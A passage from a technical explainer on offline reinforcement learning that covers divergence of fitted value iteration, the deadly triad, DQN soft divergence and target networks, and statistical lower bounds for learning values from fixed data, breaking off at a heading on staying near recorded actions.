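Park and colleagues then tested four standard offline methods, one of them pure imitation, on four simulated robot tasks with datasets of up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual size. On one task, which involved picking up and placing eight cubes, all four methods scored 0% however much data they had. The same methods did well on versions with fewer objects and data from the same scripts, which suggests that the coverage was good enough. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the normal size, did not solve the problem either. On a large maze, a method that learns values without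 bootstrapping did far better than the other three.

Using multi-step targets in one of the standard methods, with no other change, improved it substantially on many of the tasks. The eight-cube task is weaker evidence about values. Multi-step targets alone still scored 0% there after a million training steps. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, which also splits the policy into one part that picks subgoals and another that reaches them, scored 20%, nearly all of it on one of the five test goals. Imitation with the same kind of split and no value function also scored 20%. The obstacle on that task seems to have been the difficulty of learning a long plan more than the accumulation of errors in the values.

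Multi-step targets have a drawback. They credit the first action with the results of whatever the recorded policy did next, so a good move followed by a blunder looks bad. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes nearly optimal behaviour within each short segment. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a method learns only from fixed-length segments, optimal and inferior policies can become indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic problems with unlimited data.

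## When repeated fitting diverges

The bounds in the previous section assume that each regression misses its targets by at most a fixed amount. If the error instead grows with the values, the values can grow without limit, even when the approximator can represent the correct values exactly. This can happen with only two states and one weight.

### Two states and one weight

The example comes from *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996), and the one-weight model of the earlier sections is a variation on it. The first state always leads to the second, there are no actions to choose between, and every reward is 0. The approximator gives the first state the value w and the second the value 2w, so w = 0 gives the exact values. In the original, the second state repeats forever, but here it repeats with probability 0.95 and otherwise ends the episode,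 so an episode visits it 20 times on average. The discount factor is also 0.95.

Each iteration computes targets from the current w and then finds the new weight w′ that fits them best. The target for the first state is 0.95 × 2w = 1.9w, and the target for the second is 0.95 × 0.95 × 2w = 1.805w. If the data contain n₁ transitions from the first state and n₂ from the second, w′ minimises

n₁ (w′ − 1.9w)² + n₂ (2w′ − 1.805w)²

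Setting the derivative to zero gives

w′ = w × (1.9 n₁ + 3.61 n₂) / (n₁ + 4 n₂)

So each iteration multiplies w by a constant that depends only on the mix of data.

| Data | Factor per iteration | w after 50 iterations, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| States in the proportion an agent visits them (1 to 20) | 0.915 | 0.012 |
| Both states equally often | 1.10 | 129 |
| First state only | 1.9 | 87 trillion |

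The two states pull w in opposite directions. At the first state, the target exceeds the estimate by 0.9w, which pushes w away from zero. At the second, the target falls short of the estimate by 0.195w, and the gradient is 2, so the pull back towards zero is 0.39w. To keep w from diverging, the data must therefore contain at least 0.9/0.39, or about 2.3, transitions from the second state for each one from the first. An agent acting in this environment collects 20. A dataset that gives the states equal weight has too few transitions from the second, even though it covers both.

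There is no maximum over actions here, so the divergence does not come from selecting overrated actions. Chance does not cause it either. Jiang and Xie stress that the divergence persists with infinite data and exact minimisation, and *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) likewise notes that such algorithms can fail even without noise. A smaller learning rate only makes w grow more slowly, because the average update still moves it in the wrong direction.

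### Removing one part of the triad

Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data make up the deadly triad, a name from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. In this example, removing any one of them stops the growth.

Suppose a table replaces the shared weight, its entries start at 1 and 2, and the data contain only the first state. The first entry moves to 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and stays there, while the second stays at 2. Both are wrong, since the true values are 0, but neither diverges. With the shared weight but no bootstrapping, the targets are the rewards that followed, which are all 0, so a single fit sets w to 0. With the shared weight, bootstrapping and on-policy data, each fit multiplies w by 0.915, so w shrinks.

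With a linear model, an algorithm can also avoid divergence by solving for the weights directly instead of iterating. The equation w = 1.10w, for example, has only one solution, w = 0. With many weights, the algorithm must solve a system of equations whose size grows with the square of the number of weights, which is impractical for a network with millions. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* therefore describes the triad as a problem for algorithms whose computation per step stays proportional to the number of weights.

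### Targets outside the function class

The approximator in the example can represent the true values, a property called realizability, but learning also requires it to represent the intermediate targets, which it can't. The Bellman operator maps the values (w, 2w) to the targets (1.9w, 1.805w). The approximator always gives the second state twice the value of the first, so no weight matches both targets unless w = 0. The regression can therefore only approximate them, and the mix of data determines how the error is split between the two states.

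The Bellman completeness condition rules this out. It means the inherent Bellman error from the previous section is zero, so the approximator can represent Tf for every function f that it can represent.

The example becomes complete if the second state's value is 0.95w instead of 2w. The targets are then 0.9025w and 0.857w, and the second is exactly 0.95 times the first. A new weight of 0.9025w fits both perfectly, so each fit multiplies w by 0.9025 whatever the mix of data, even if the second state never appears. The mix mattered before only because no single weight could fit both targets.

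A richer class of functions can be further from completeness than a smaller class it contains. For the two states, a model that can only output zeros is complete, because zeros lead to targets of zero. The one-weight model can also output zeros, but it is not complete. A table is complete because it can represent anything. Jiang and Xie note that this makes it hard to choose between models offline.

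Completeness holds in some problems. If the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in known features, then Tf is linear in those features for any f, so the class of linear functions is complete. Grouping states also gives a complete class if all the states in a group have the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. People working on real problems rarely know that either condition holds, and Jiang and Xie report that researchers still disagree about how to regard the completeness assumption.

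### Failures and successes in the 1990s

Experimenters ran into this problem before the theory was in place. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning: Safely Approximating the Value Function*, Boyan and Moore (1994) ran value iteration on small control problems, fitting a function to a fixed sample of states at each iteration. Their values are costs, so lower is better.

The simplest task was to walk across a unit square to a goal in the top right corner, in steps of length 0.05 with a penalty of 0.5 each. The true total penalty from a point (x, y) is the plane 20 − 10x − 10y. A linear fit on 256 random points reached it, but only after more than 500 iterations. A quadratic fit diverged, although it can represent the same plane and always had a smaller fitting error than the linear fit.

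Repeated fitting diverges here because a quadratic cannot match the intermediate targets. After 12 iterations of exact value iteration, every point more than 12 steps from the goal has the same estimated cost, 6, since any 12 steps cost that much. The function is flat across these points and slopes down near the goal. A quadratic that is flat in the middle and bends down at one corner must also dip at the opposite corner. In the next round of targets, costs therefore fall as the agent steps away from the goal. The dip deepens with each iteration, and the final policy moves the agent away from the goal.

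Boyan and Moore then tried more flexible approximators. In the table, "lucky" marks runs that fitted the intermediate functions badly but still ended with an optimal policy, and a dash marks combinations they did not report.

| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Local weighted regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk across a square | Lucky | Diverged | Converged | Lucky |
| The same, with costly puddles | – | – | Diverged | Diverged |
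| Car too weak to climb a hill directly | – | – | Converged | Diverged |

Of these results, the puddle one is the strongest evidence that a better approximator may not solve the problem. Local weighted regression, which predicts each value mainly from nearby points, could fit the true function for that task almost perfectly, yet it still diverged reliably.

Boyan and Moore's remedy, Grow-Support, avoids bootstrapping. The algorithm starts from the goal and adds a state to its training set only after a simulated run under the current policy shows that the estimated cost can be achieved. It reached a near-optimal policy in every case in the table. But it needs a model of the problem, and they described it only for problems without randomness.

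A year later, Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, published a counterexample in which the approximator doesn't cause the divergence. In the form that textbooks now use, six states all lead to a seventh, which leads to itself, and every reward is 0. The value of state i is 2wᵢ + w₈ for the first six states, and the value of the seventh is w₇ + 2w₈. With eight weights for seven states, this model can represent any table of values, so it is complete, and a full regression at each iteration would reproduce exact value iteration.

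Ordinary temporal-difference learning, however, takes a small step at each state and then computes new targets, instead of running a full regression. An upward step at any of the first six states raises w₈, which counts double in the seventh state's value. If all seven states get equal numbers of updates, the seventh state's value is raised this way six times for each correction of its own. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first six values settle at about 85% of the seventh. Their target is 99% of the seventh and rises as they do, so all seven values grow without limit. With small steps, this happens at any discount factor above about 0.88.

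Baird's solution was to let the update change the target as well as the estimate, so that it directly reduces the gap between them. In the two-state example, the gap at the first state is 0.9w, and closing it drives w to 0. Jiang and Xie explain that the method has a flaw when outcomes are random. A squared gap that uses one sampled next state includes the random variation of the target, which depends on the function being learned. Minimising the squared gap therefore favours functions that give all the possible next states similar values, whether or not those values are right. Baird proposed drawing two independent next states for each pair, but this requires a simulator because a log of real events contains only one.

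Sutton's successes were on Boyan and Moore's tasks and one larger task. His approximator used sparse coarse coding, which lays several slightly offset grids over the state space and stores a weight for each cell. A state's value is the sum of the weights of the cells that contain it, one from each grid. If there are ten grids and two states share three cells, an update at one state changes the other's value by 30% as much. An update never changes another state's value more than that of the state being updated. This rules out the problem in the two-state example, where updating one state's value moved the next state's value twice as far. Updates at several states can still combine to cause divergence.

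Learning online may also have helped Sutton, because his data then contained states about as often as the agent visited them, while Boyan and Moore weighted their sampled states equally. That difference alone changes the factor in the two-state example from 1.10 to 0.915. Sutton's results also count against abandoning bootstrapping. When he trained on actual outcomes instead, as Boyan and Moore had suggested, performance was always substantially worse.

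### Approximators that only average

Gordon's *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1995) identifies a class of approximators for which repeated fitting cannot diverge. One is k-nearest-neighbour, which predicts the value at a point by averaging the targets at the k closest recorded points. QuantEcon, a teaching project in computational economics, illustrates a smoother version with weights that decline with distance and sum to one at every point.

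The proof compares two sets of targets that differ by at most M anywhere. If both sets are averaged with the same weights, the results also differ by at most M, because an average of the differences cannot exceed the largest difference. The fit therefore never widens the largest gap between two functions. The Bellman operator shrinks that gap by at least a factor of γ, so applying the operator and then the fit does too. Repeating the two steps converges from any starting function.

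The least-squares fit in the two-state example lacks this property. If both states have a target of 1 and equal weight, the best fit is w = 0.6, which gives the second state a value of 1.2, larger than either target. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original version, where the second state always leads back to itself, the two targets are always equal. Each iteration therefore multiplies w by 1.2γ, so w diverges whenever γ is above 5/6.

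Gordon also showed that approximate value iteration of this kind is exact value iteration for a different problem. With k-nearest-neighbour, every move in that problem ends with a random jump to one of the k nearest recorded states. The resulting values may be poor estimates for the original problem, but they are exact for the modified one, so they cannot exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ.

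Grouping states and giving each group one value is also a form of averaging. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that it converges, with a largest error of at most e/(1 − γ), where e is the largest spread of true values within a group. They gave an example that reaches this bound, which is 10 for a spread of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. They applied the method to Tetris, grouping positions by the height of the wall and the number of holes in it, which reduces the 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns of filled squares to at most 4,221 groups. Stachurski later derived bounds on the quality of the resulting policies in *Continuous State Dynamic Programming via Nonexpansive Approximation* (2006), for a wider family of approximators that never increase the largest difference between two value functions.

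Averaging limits accuracy. An average cannot go above the highest target or below the lowest, so it can never continue a trend beyond the data. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (Qi, 2026) makes the trade-off between stability and accuracy precise for control problems in continuous time, in which an algorithm works backwards from the end in many small time steps and refits the value function at each. If the fit can magnify an error by a factor Λ, the error can grow by Λ raised to the number of steps. A factor of 1.01 allows an error to grow about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps, and halving the time step squares that number. Averaging schemes have a factor of exactly 1. However, when they interpolate between grid points, halving the spacing of the points reduces the error by a factor of four at best, even if the true function is smooth enough for other schemes to do better.

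Qi also finds that Λ depends on where the sample points are placed. Randomly drawn points form clusters, which can make Λ very large for accurate schemes, so Qi uses evenly spread points and explicitly rejects a replay buffer. Qi assumes known dynamics and does not claim that sampled Q-learning converges. The worst-case growth per iteration is γΛ, so discounting leaves room for Λ to exceed 1, but only by about 1% at a discount factor of 0.99. An ordinary neural network does not guarantee that Λ stays within this limit.

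### How often deep Q-networks diverge

DQN combines all three parts of the triad, but it learned to play Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) measured how often training with this combination diverges. They trained 336 variants on 57 games, three times each, for about 20 million frames. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence.

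The experiments varied each part of the triad separately. No run produced an infinite value, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning without a target network.

| Change | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that sum 10 rewards before bootstrapping, instead of 1 | 94% | 21% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | 53% | 67% |
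| Replay that strongly favours pairs with large errors, instead of uniform replay | 52% | 77% |

The first and last rows match the theory, since longer targets bootstrap less and uneven replay takes the data further from what the agent would visit. The middle row surprised the researchers, who had expected large networks to behave more like tabular value functions. Lack of completeness may explain this result, because a richer function class can be further from being complete, but the experiment did not test this. Larger networks also earned higher scores, even though their values were less stable.

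In many runs, estimates rose past a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this recovery by adding a second weight u to the two-state example, so that the values became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values first grew as before, then converged to 0. The extra weight lets training change the ratio between the two values, which the original example fixes at 2. A network can change such ratios in many more ways.

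Soft divergence was correlated with low scores, though some agents with value estimates around 1,000 still played well. These estimates were all far too high but ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

These agents chose their own actions and could correct some of their mistakes, which probably helped. Theory for the linear case points the same way. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights of linear Q-learning stay bounded when the agent follows a suitably softened version of its greedy policy with some random exploration. In 2025, Xinyu Liu, Zixuan Xie and Shangtong Zhang proved how fast the weights reach a bounded region. Neither result shows that the weights converge to a single solution or that the solution is good. Nor do the results apply to an offline learner, whose data do not follow its policy.

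### Predicting divergence from the kernel

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, studied that harder case. They use the neural tangent kernel to define a matrix for a dataset of recorded pairs:

A = γ G(next, recorded) − G(recorded, recorded)

The matrix G(recorded, recorded) contains the kernel values between recorded state-action pairs. G(next, recorded) contains the kernel values between the pairs used in the targets and the recorded pairs. Each target pair consists of a recorded next state and the greedy action there. With a small learning rate η, one round of updates multiplies the vector of temporal-difference errors by (I + ηA), where I is the identity matrix.

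The eigenvalues of A give the rates at which patterns of error grow or shrink. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the matching pattern grows and the values diverge. Yue and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue as their measure. In the two-state example, the only nonzero eigenvalue is the sum of the pushes on w. It equals 0.9 when only the first state is in the data and 0.9 − 0.39 = 0.51 with one transition from each state. With 20 transitions from the second state, it is 0.9 − 20 × 0.39 = −6.9, and w converges.

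For a real network, both the kernel and the greedy actions change during training, so the sign of an eigenvalue at one moment might mean little. In experiments on simulated robots, Yue and colleagues found that both eventually settled. The kernel kept growing, but the relative sizes of its entries stopped changing, and the greedy actions moved to the edge of the allowed range and stayed there. Their theorem assumes this behaviour, which they admit they can't fully explain.

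Their predictions were still accurate. Across a range of discount factors, the runs with a clearly positive eigenvalue were the ones that diverged, and within a run the eigenvalue rose sharply as the values began to grow rapidly. They could also predict when the values of a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent would become infinite. The kernel of such a network grows in proportion to the values, so the values grow at a rate proportional to their square, and one divided by the value falls linearly. They fitted the line 0.87 − 0.00144t to steps 450 to 500 of one run. The line reaches zero near step 605, which is where the network's values became infinite.

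Most practitioners use Adam, an optimiser that keeps each weight's step roughly the same size however large the gradient is. Yue and colleagues proved that a diverging network grows much more slowly under Adam, with its weights growing in proportion to time and its values growing as time raised to the number of layers. Three-layer networks showed the predicted cubic growth. Van Hasselt and colleagues also trained with Adam, which may be one reason none of their runs reached infinity in 20 million frames.

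### What target networks can and cannot fix

A target network keeps the targets fixed between refreshes, which is enough to prevent divergence in Baird's example. The model can represent any table of values, so if the learner takes enough steps between refreshes, it fits the fixed targets exactly. Each refresh then amounts to one step of exact value iteration, and the values converge.

The two-state example is different because even the best possible fit to the frozen targets multiplies w by 1.10. Taking more steps between refreshes only brings the learner closer to that growth at each refresh. Van Hasselt and colleagues confirm that a target network slows the divergence in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example without preventing it.

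In Atari games, target networks made soft divergence much less common. To separate this effect from that of reducing maximisation bias, the researchers tested a variant that chose the next action with the target network but took that action's value from the current network. This reduces the bias, but the targets still change as the current network is updated. The variant showed soft divergence in 33% of runs, compared with 61% for plain Q-learning and about 10% for double Q-learning, which chooses the action with the current network and takes its value from the target network. Even with double Q-learning, replaying some transitions much more often than others raised the rate from 2% to 23%.

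Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, 2021) proved that linear methods, including Q-learning, converge off-policy when they use a target network and ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights. The target network also needs a modified update rule that keeps its weights within set limits.

In the two-state example, with one transition from each state, adding a penalty of λw′² to the squared errors changes the factor from 5.51/5 to 5.51/(5 + λ), which is below 1 once λ exceeds 0.51. The penalty introduces no error here, because the right weight is 0. Suppose instead that both states end the episode at once, the first with a reward of 2 and the second with a reward of 4. The right weight is then 2, but the fit gives 1.81 with λ = 0.51, and a stronger penalty makes the weight smaller still.

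No comparable proof covers the deep networks that practitioners train, and Yue and colleagues' theorem does not include target networks. They found that an agent may not always need one. On two simulated walking robots, an online actor-critic agent without a target network scored almost nothing, but it did as well as the standard version once they added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the value network.

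## What no algorithm can guarantee

Since 2020, a series of proofs has shown that no algorithm can always learn correct values from good data, even when the approximator can represent them. The divergence in the previous section is still partly due to the algorithm, because solving for the weight directly gives the right answer in the two-state example, while repeated fitting sends the weight to infinity.

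The two-world argument concerned actions with unrelated values, but realizability can relate them. Suppose the right answers are a weighted sum of d known features, and the data vary along all d feature directions. Ordinary least squares regression then recovers the weights with a squared error proportional to d/n for n samples, so it predicts well even at inputs missing from the data. Reinforcement learning with a single step is the same problem, but the guarantee fails with more steps.

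### An error that doubles at every step

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) describe a problem in which estimating the value of a single policy takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. This happens even though the linear features represent the values of every policy exactly, a stronger assumption than realizability, and the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible.

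In a version with eight features and 20 steps, each step has four ordinary states and one special state, with two actions, a and b. From an ordinary state, a leads to the special state of the next step, and b leads to the same ordinary state one step later. The special state always leads to the next special state. Each of the eight ordinary state-action pairs has its own feature. The special state is represented by 1/2 on each of the four features for action a, so its value is half the sum of the four ordinary values for action a, or twice their average. The data contain all the ordinary pairs equally often and never the special state.

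Ordinary states give no reward until the last step, when they give 1 or −1 at random, with a mean of r₀. The special state in the last step is therefore worth 2r₀. One step earlier, action a in an ordinary state leads to that special state, so the action is also worth 2r₀, which makes the special state at that earlier step worth 4r₀. The value doubles with each step back, so the special state in which the episode starts is worth 2²⁰r₀.

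Suppose r₀ is either 0 or 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The starting state has value 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The data differ only in whether the final rewards come from a fair coin or one with a bias of about a millionth. Telling these coins apart takes about 2⁴⁰ flips, or a trillion. With d features and H steps, the number of flips needed grows as (d/2)^H.

When least squares works backwards from the last step, its error at the special state doubles with each step. If its estimates for the ordinary states at the last step are all 0.001 too high, its estimate for the special state is 0.002 too high. That estimate is the target for action a one step earlier, so the estimate for the special state there is 0.004 too high. At the start of the episode the error is about 1,000, although no return can exceed 20. Random errors at the last step would partly cancel, but at every earlier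 step the four targets contain the same estimate, so they share its error.

The problem has only 100 states, and an agent that could act would solve it in one move, because its first reward in the starting state would be 0.5 in one case and 0 in the other. The same difficulty arises in choosing a policy as well as in evaluating one. If the agent first chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and entering this problem, it has to know the problem's value to choose well.

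The features can represent the true values but are not Bellman complete. If a guess assigns the value x to the next special state, then the targets for action a in the ordinary states are all x, and a linear function that fits them must assign 2x to the current special state. But that state's target is its reward plus x. The two are equal only when x equals that reward, which holds only for the true values.

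Wang, Foster and Kakade also show that realizability is enough if the data are close to what the policy would visit. At each step, their bound multiplies the squared error by the largest ratio, across feature directions, between the weight from the policy's next state-action pairs and the weight from the data. Over 20 steps, a ratio of 1.1 compounds to about 6.7, and a ratio of 4 to about a trillion.

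### Data on every reachable pair

In that example, the policy spends all its time in states missing from the data, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. In 2019, Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that realizability would not be enough even when the coefficient is small. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021).

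Their problem has one real decision. One action gives a known value of 3/8 (ignoring discounting). The other leads to a random member of a set of "planted" states, hidden among many intermediate states. A planted state leads either to X, worth 1, or to Y, worth 0. No policy can reach the remaining intermediate states, which lead to Y or to a third state, Z. The problem comes in two versions.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
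|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that any other intermediate state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Value of Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of recorded transitions that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of recorded transitions that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The agent should take the action with the known 3/8 in version 1 and the other action in version 2. The data cover all the intermediate states equally, planted or not, and record where each one led, but not what happens in Z. The last two rows of the table are the same in both versions, so counting outcomes does not help tell the versions apart.

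An algorithm can tell the two versions apart only if the data contain repeated visits to the same intermediate state. A state that has led to X once will do so again with probability 1/4 in version 1 and 1/2 in version 2. With S states, repeats are rare until the dataset has about √S samples. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of S. Since S can be as large as we like, no fixed amount of data is enough.

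This happens even with a function class of only two functions, one for each version. Within each version, every policy has the same values, so the class represents the values of all policies. No policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data. The argument needs only three steps: the decision, an intermediate state and the outcome.

The difficulty is having to guess the value of Z, an unvisited state. If Z is worth 1/3, the average target for an intermediate state is 1/8 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4, which matches the function for version 1. If Z is worth 1, the average is 1/2, which matches the function for version 2. Each function therefore looks consistent with the data, whichever version produced them. The data would be more useful without the unreachable states, because the share of transitions to X would then directly give the value of the second action.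 Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. An agent that could act would avoid it, because trying the second action a hundred times would almost always show which version it was in.

The first result uses a dataset with states that no policy can reach, which may seem unfair. Foster and colleagues therefore proved a second result for data that a mixture of policies could have collected. They replaced Z with another layer of planted and unplanted states and repeated this several times, so policies can reach the final Z but almost never do. In this setting, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

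These constructions depend on random transitions. If every state-action pair had only one possible next state, realizability and a small concentrability coefficient would be enough, because an algorithm could measure the Bellman error directly from single transitions.

Completeness would also help, but here it would require an enormous function class. Computing the targets of version 1's function under version 2's transitions gives 1/2 at each planted state and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 at every other intermediate state. Because the targets differ in this way, a complete class must contain a separate function for every possible planted set. With only 40 intermediate states, 10 of them planted, there are about 848 million such sets.

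### Data on the best policy only

Real logs seldom cover every state-action pair that some policy could reach, so many offline methods require only that the data cover a good policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) settled an open question in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* by showing that this is not enough, even when the function class is both realizable and complete.

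In one problem, the agent first chooses between u and v. One pays 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + Δ. The one more likely to pay leads to a random state in a large group B, and the other to a random state in a large group A. Every state in A then leads to s_A, and every state in B to s_B. In either of these final states, the agent chooses x, y or z. In s_B, z pays 1. In s_A, z pays 0, one of x and y pays 1, and the other pays −2. The data contain u and v equally often, but only z in the final states.

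The best action is worth 1 in both final states, so every state in A and B has an optimal value of 1. The only unknowns are which of u and v is better and which of x and y is good in s_A. Four functions represent these cases, and they form a complete class. The data cover the best policy well, since that policy visits no state-action pair more than twice as often as the pair appears in the data.

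If the agent knew whether to take x or y, it would lose only Δ by choosing the wrong one of u and v. But neither x nor y is in the data, and a wrong guess between them loses 3. The safe plan is to reach s_B and take z, which requires knowing whether u or v leads to group B. The data are separate transitions, so the agent can trace u or v to s_B only if the state it led to in one record also appears in another record as leading to s_B. Such a match is unlikely until the dataset has about √S samples, where S is the number of states. The agent could instead compare the rewards of u and v, but this takes about 1/Δ² samples, which is on the order of 10,000 when Δ = 0.01. With too few samples for either method, the agent can expect to lose about 0.5, or fifty times Δ.

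Liu and colleagues proved a similar bound for data made up of whole episodes, using a longer version of the problem. In their bound, the number of episodes needed grows as the smallest of √S, 1/Δ² and a quantity exponential in the horizon.

Estimating the optimal values is easy in this problem because the four candidates are almost the same wherever there is data, but choosing an action that is safe under all four is hard. Liu and colleagues show that learning becomes possible if the best action beats every other by a clear margin in every state, or if the objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy.

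Another remedy is a richer function class. The class in this problem contains only optimal values, so it can't express the value of taking z everywhere, which is 0 from group A. Jiang and Xie describe guarantees for data that cover a single good policy, but those guarantees require the class to represent the values of every policy the algorithm might choose, including cautious ones.

### Learners that explore

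In all three problems, an agent that could act would soon find the right choice. But Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, constructed a problem that no exploring agent can solve without exponentially many samples. This holds even though the optimal values are linear in known features and the best action in every state is better than the next best by at least a fixed amount.

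The problem has a huge number of actions, one of them secret, and a state named after each action. An ordinary action moves the agent to the state of that name with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to a dead end. The rewards for ordinary actions don't depend on which action is secret until the last step, when they reveal it. The agent can therefore identify the secret action only by guessing it or by reaching the last step.

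A learner is very unlikely to guess the right action or to survive to the 30th step. The number of actions grows as e^(d/288), where d is roughly the number of features, so 5,760 features allow about 485 million actions. There can be this many because a space of d dimensions has exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, and each action gets its own. The chance of surviving to the 30th step is at most one in 537 million.

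If there is a gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, a simulator that can start in any state removes the difficulty, because the agent can go straight to the informative pairs. Wang, Wang and Kakade note that a modest number of samples is then enough. Weisz and colleagues had already proved in 2020 that even a simulator doesn't help without the gap.

### What is enough

The positive results need conditions on both the functions and the data. Under Bellman completeness, as Jiang and Xie show, the coverage bound for evaluating a fixed policy takes this form, up to a constant factor and with probability at least 1 − δ:

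|estimated return − true return| ≲ Vmax/(1 − γ) × √( C log(|F|/δ) / n )

Vmax is the largest possible return, C is the concentrability coefficient, |F| is the number of functions in the class and n is the number of recorded transitions. The number of states does not appear. |F| appears only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand functions to a million roughly doubles the data required when δ is not tiny.

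With linear features, as in the one-weight model, the data need not include the pairs the policy visits, provided the data cover the policy's feature directions. Jiang and Xie report the stronger result that estimating a policy's return requires the data to cover only its average feature vector. Suppose a policy divides its time equally between two pairs with features (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the data contain only a pair with features (1, 0). That vector is the average of the policy's two, so C can be replaced by 1. The errors along the second feature are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the return. The estimated values of the two pairs may still be wrong, so this coverage is not enough for choosing between them.

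In the doubling example, the data covered every feature direction evenly, and the special state's features would give a coefficient of only 8 at each step. If completeness held, an ordinary amount of such data would be enough to estimate the starting state's value, but without it the estimate requires a trillion samples.

Another option is to keep realizability and strengthen the condition on the data. Jiang and Xie describe a method that compares two candidate functions by grouping state-action pairs so that each function is nearly constant within a group. Averaging within groups cannot make repeated fitting diverge. According to Foster and colleagues, the method works if no state is much more likely to follow any pair, recorded or not, than it is to be the starting state of a recorded transition. State Z violates this condition, because many recorded transitions lead there but none start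 there.

An agent that can explore doesn't need to be given data with good coverage, but the environment must allow such data to exist. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the smallest concentrability coefficient that any dataset could achieve, even one designed with perfect knowledge of the environment. They prove that it depends only on the highest probability with which any policy reaches each state-action pair at each step. Coverability equals the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum is largest.

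In the planted-state problem, this total is at most 4 however many intermediate states there are, because the agent can't steer towards a particular one. In a tree with 20 binary choices, it is about a million, because the agent can reach any final pair with certainty. It is also very large in the problem with the secret action, where the agent can reach any chosen one of the 485 million states with a probability of at least one in six.

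Xie and colleagues show that completeness and low coverability together make exploration efficient. The algorithm they analyse, GOLF, keeps every value function that fits the data so far and follows the greedy policy of the most optimistic one. If that function predicts too high a return, the agent collects data that count as evidence against it. Low coverability limits how often this can happen, because policies can't keep reaching regions that earlier ones hardly visited. The average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√T over T episodes, and the agent doesn't need to know the ideal data distribution.

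Coverage of the best policy alone does not help, because every environment has a data distribution that covers its best policy perfectly, namely that policy's own visits. The existence of such a distribution therefore doesn't indicate how hard the policy is to find. Xie and colleagues left open whether exploration could work with realizability instead of completeness.

### Do trained networks meet these cases?

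These proofs apply to every algorithm, including those that use a larger network or a better optimiser. A network whose features come from earlier training, and in which only the last layer learns, is exactly the linear model of Wang, Foster and Kakade. There is also evidence that real networks multiply errors in a similar way. Yue and colleagues predicted divergence using a matrix that compares target pairs with recorded pairs, much as the factor in Wang, Foster and Kakade's bound does.

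The positive results also don't cover practical algorithms. Jiang and Xie explain that the methods with the best guarantees must minimise over one function while maximising over another, which is hard to do reliably with neural networks. Practical versions use ordinary bootstrapped updates instead, and so lose the guarantee. The bound above depends on a count of functions, and it has been difficult to replace that count with a measure suited to networks because each round's targets depend on the same data as the earlier rounds.

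Choosing between trained networks is also a problem in offline reinforcement learning. In an example from Foster and colleagues, one of two candidate value functions is exactly right, but it is impossible to tell from the data which one. In image classification, a developer can compare two models on held-out examples.

The case for discounting these results is that each proof needs only one bad problem, and those problems are very contrived. The special state's features are a precise combination of the others, and its rewards double in step with them. Z's value is set exactly so that planted and unplanted states are equally good. Exploration fails only when the number of actions grows exponentially. The proofs give no estimate of how often similar problems occur in robotics or games, and deep Q-learning has succeeded on many tasks for which nobody has verified completeness.

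The planted-state problem also removes the resemblance between states that makes networks useful. Its states are only labels, so seeing one planted state doesn't help a learner recognise another. If the planted states in a real task shared some visible feature, such as an open door in the camera image, a network could learn to distinguish them from other states after a modest number of transitions. That would be a further assumption about the task, and it doesn't help with the two-function class in the proof.

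## Learning without consulting unvisited pairs

When the data don't determine the value of an unvisited state-action pair, a learner can try to avoid using that value. Several methods compute their targets only from pairs in the data or close to them, which prevents or at least limits extrapolation error in the targets.

### Staying close to recorded actions

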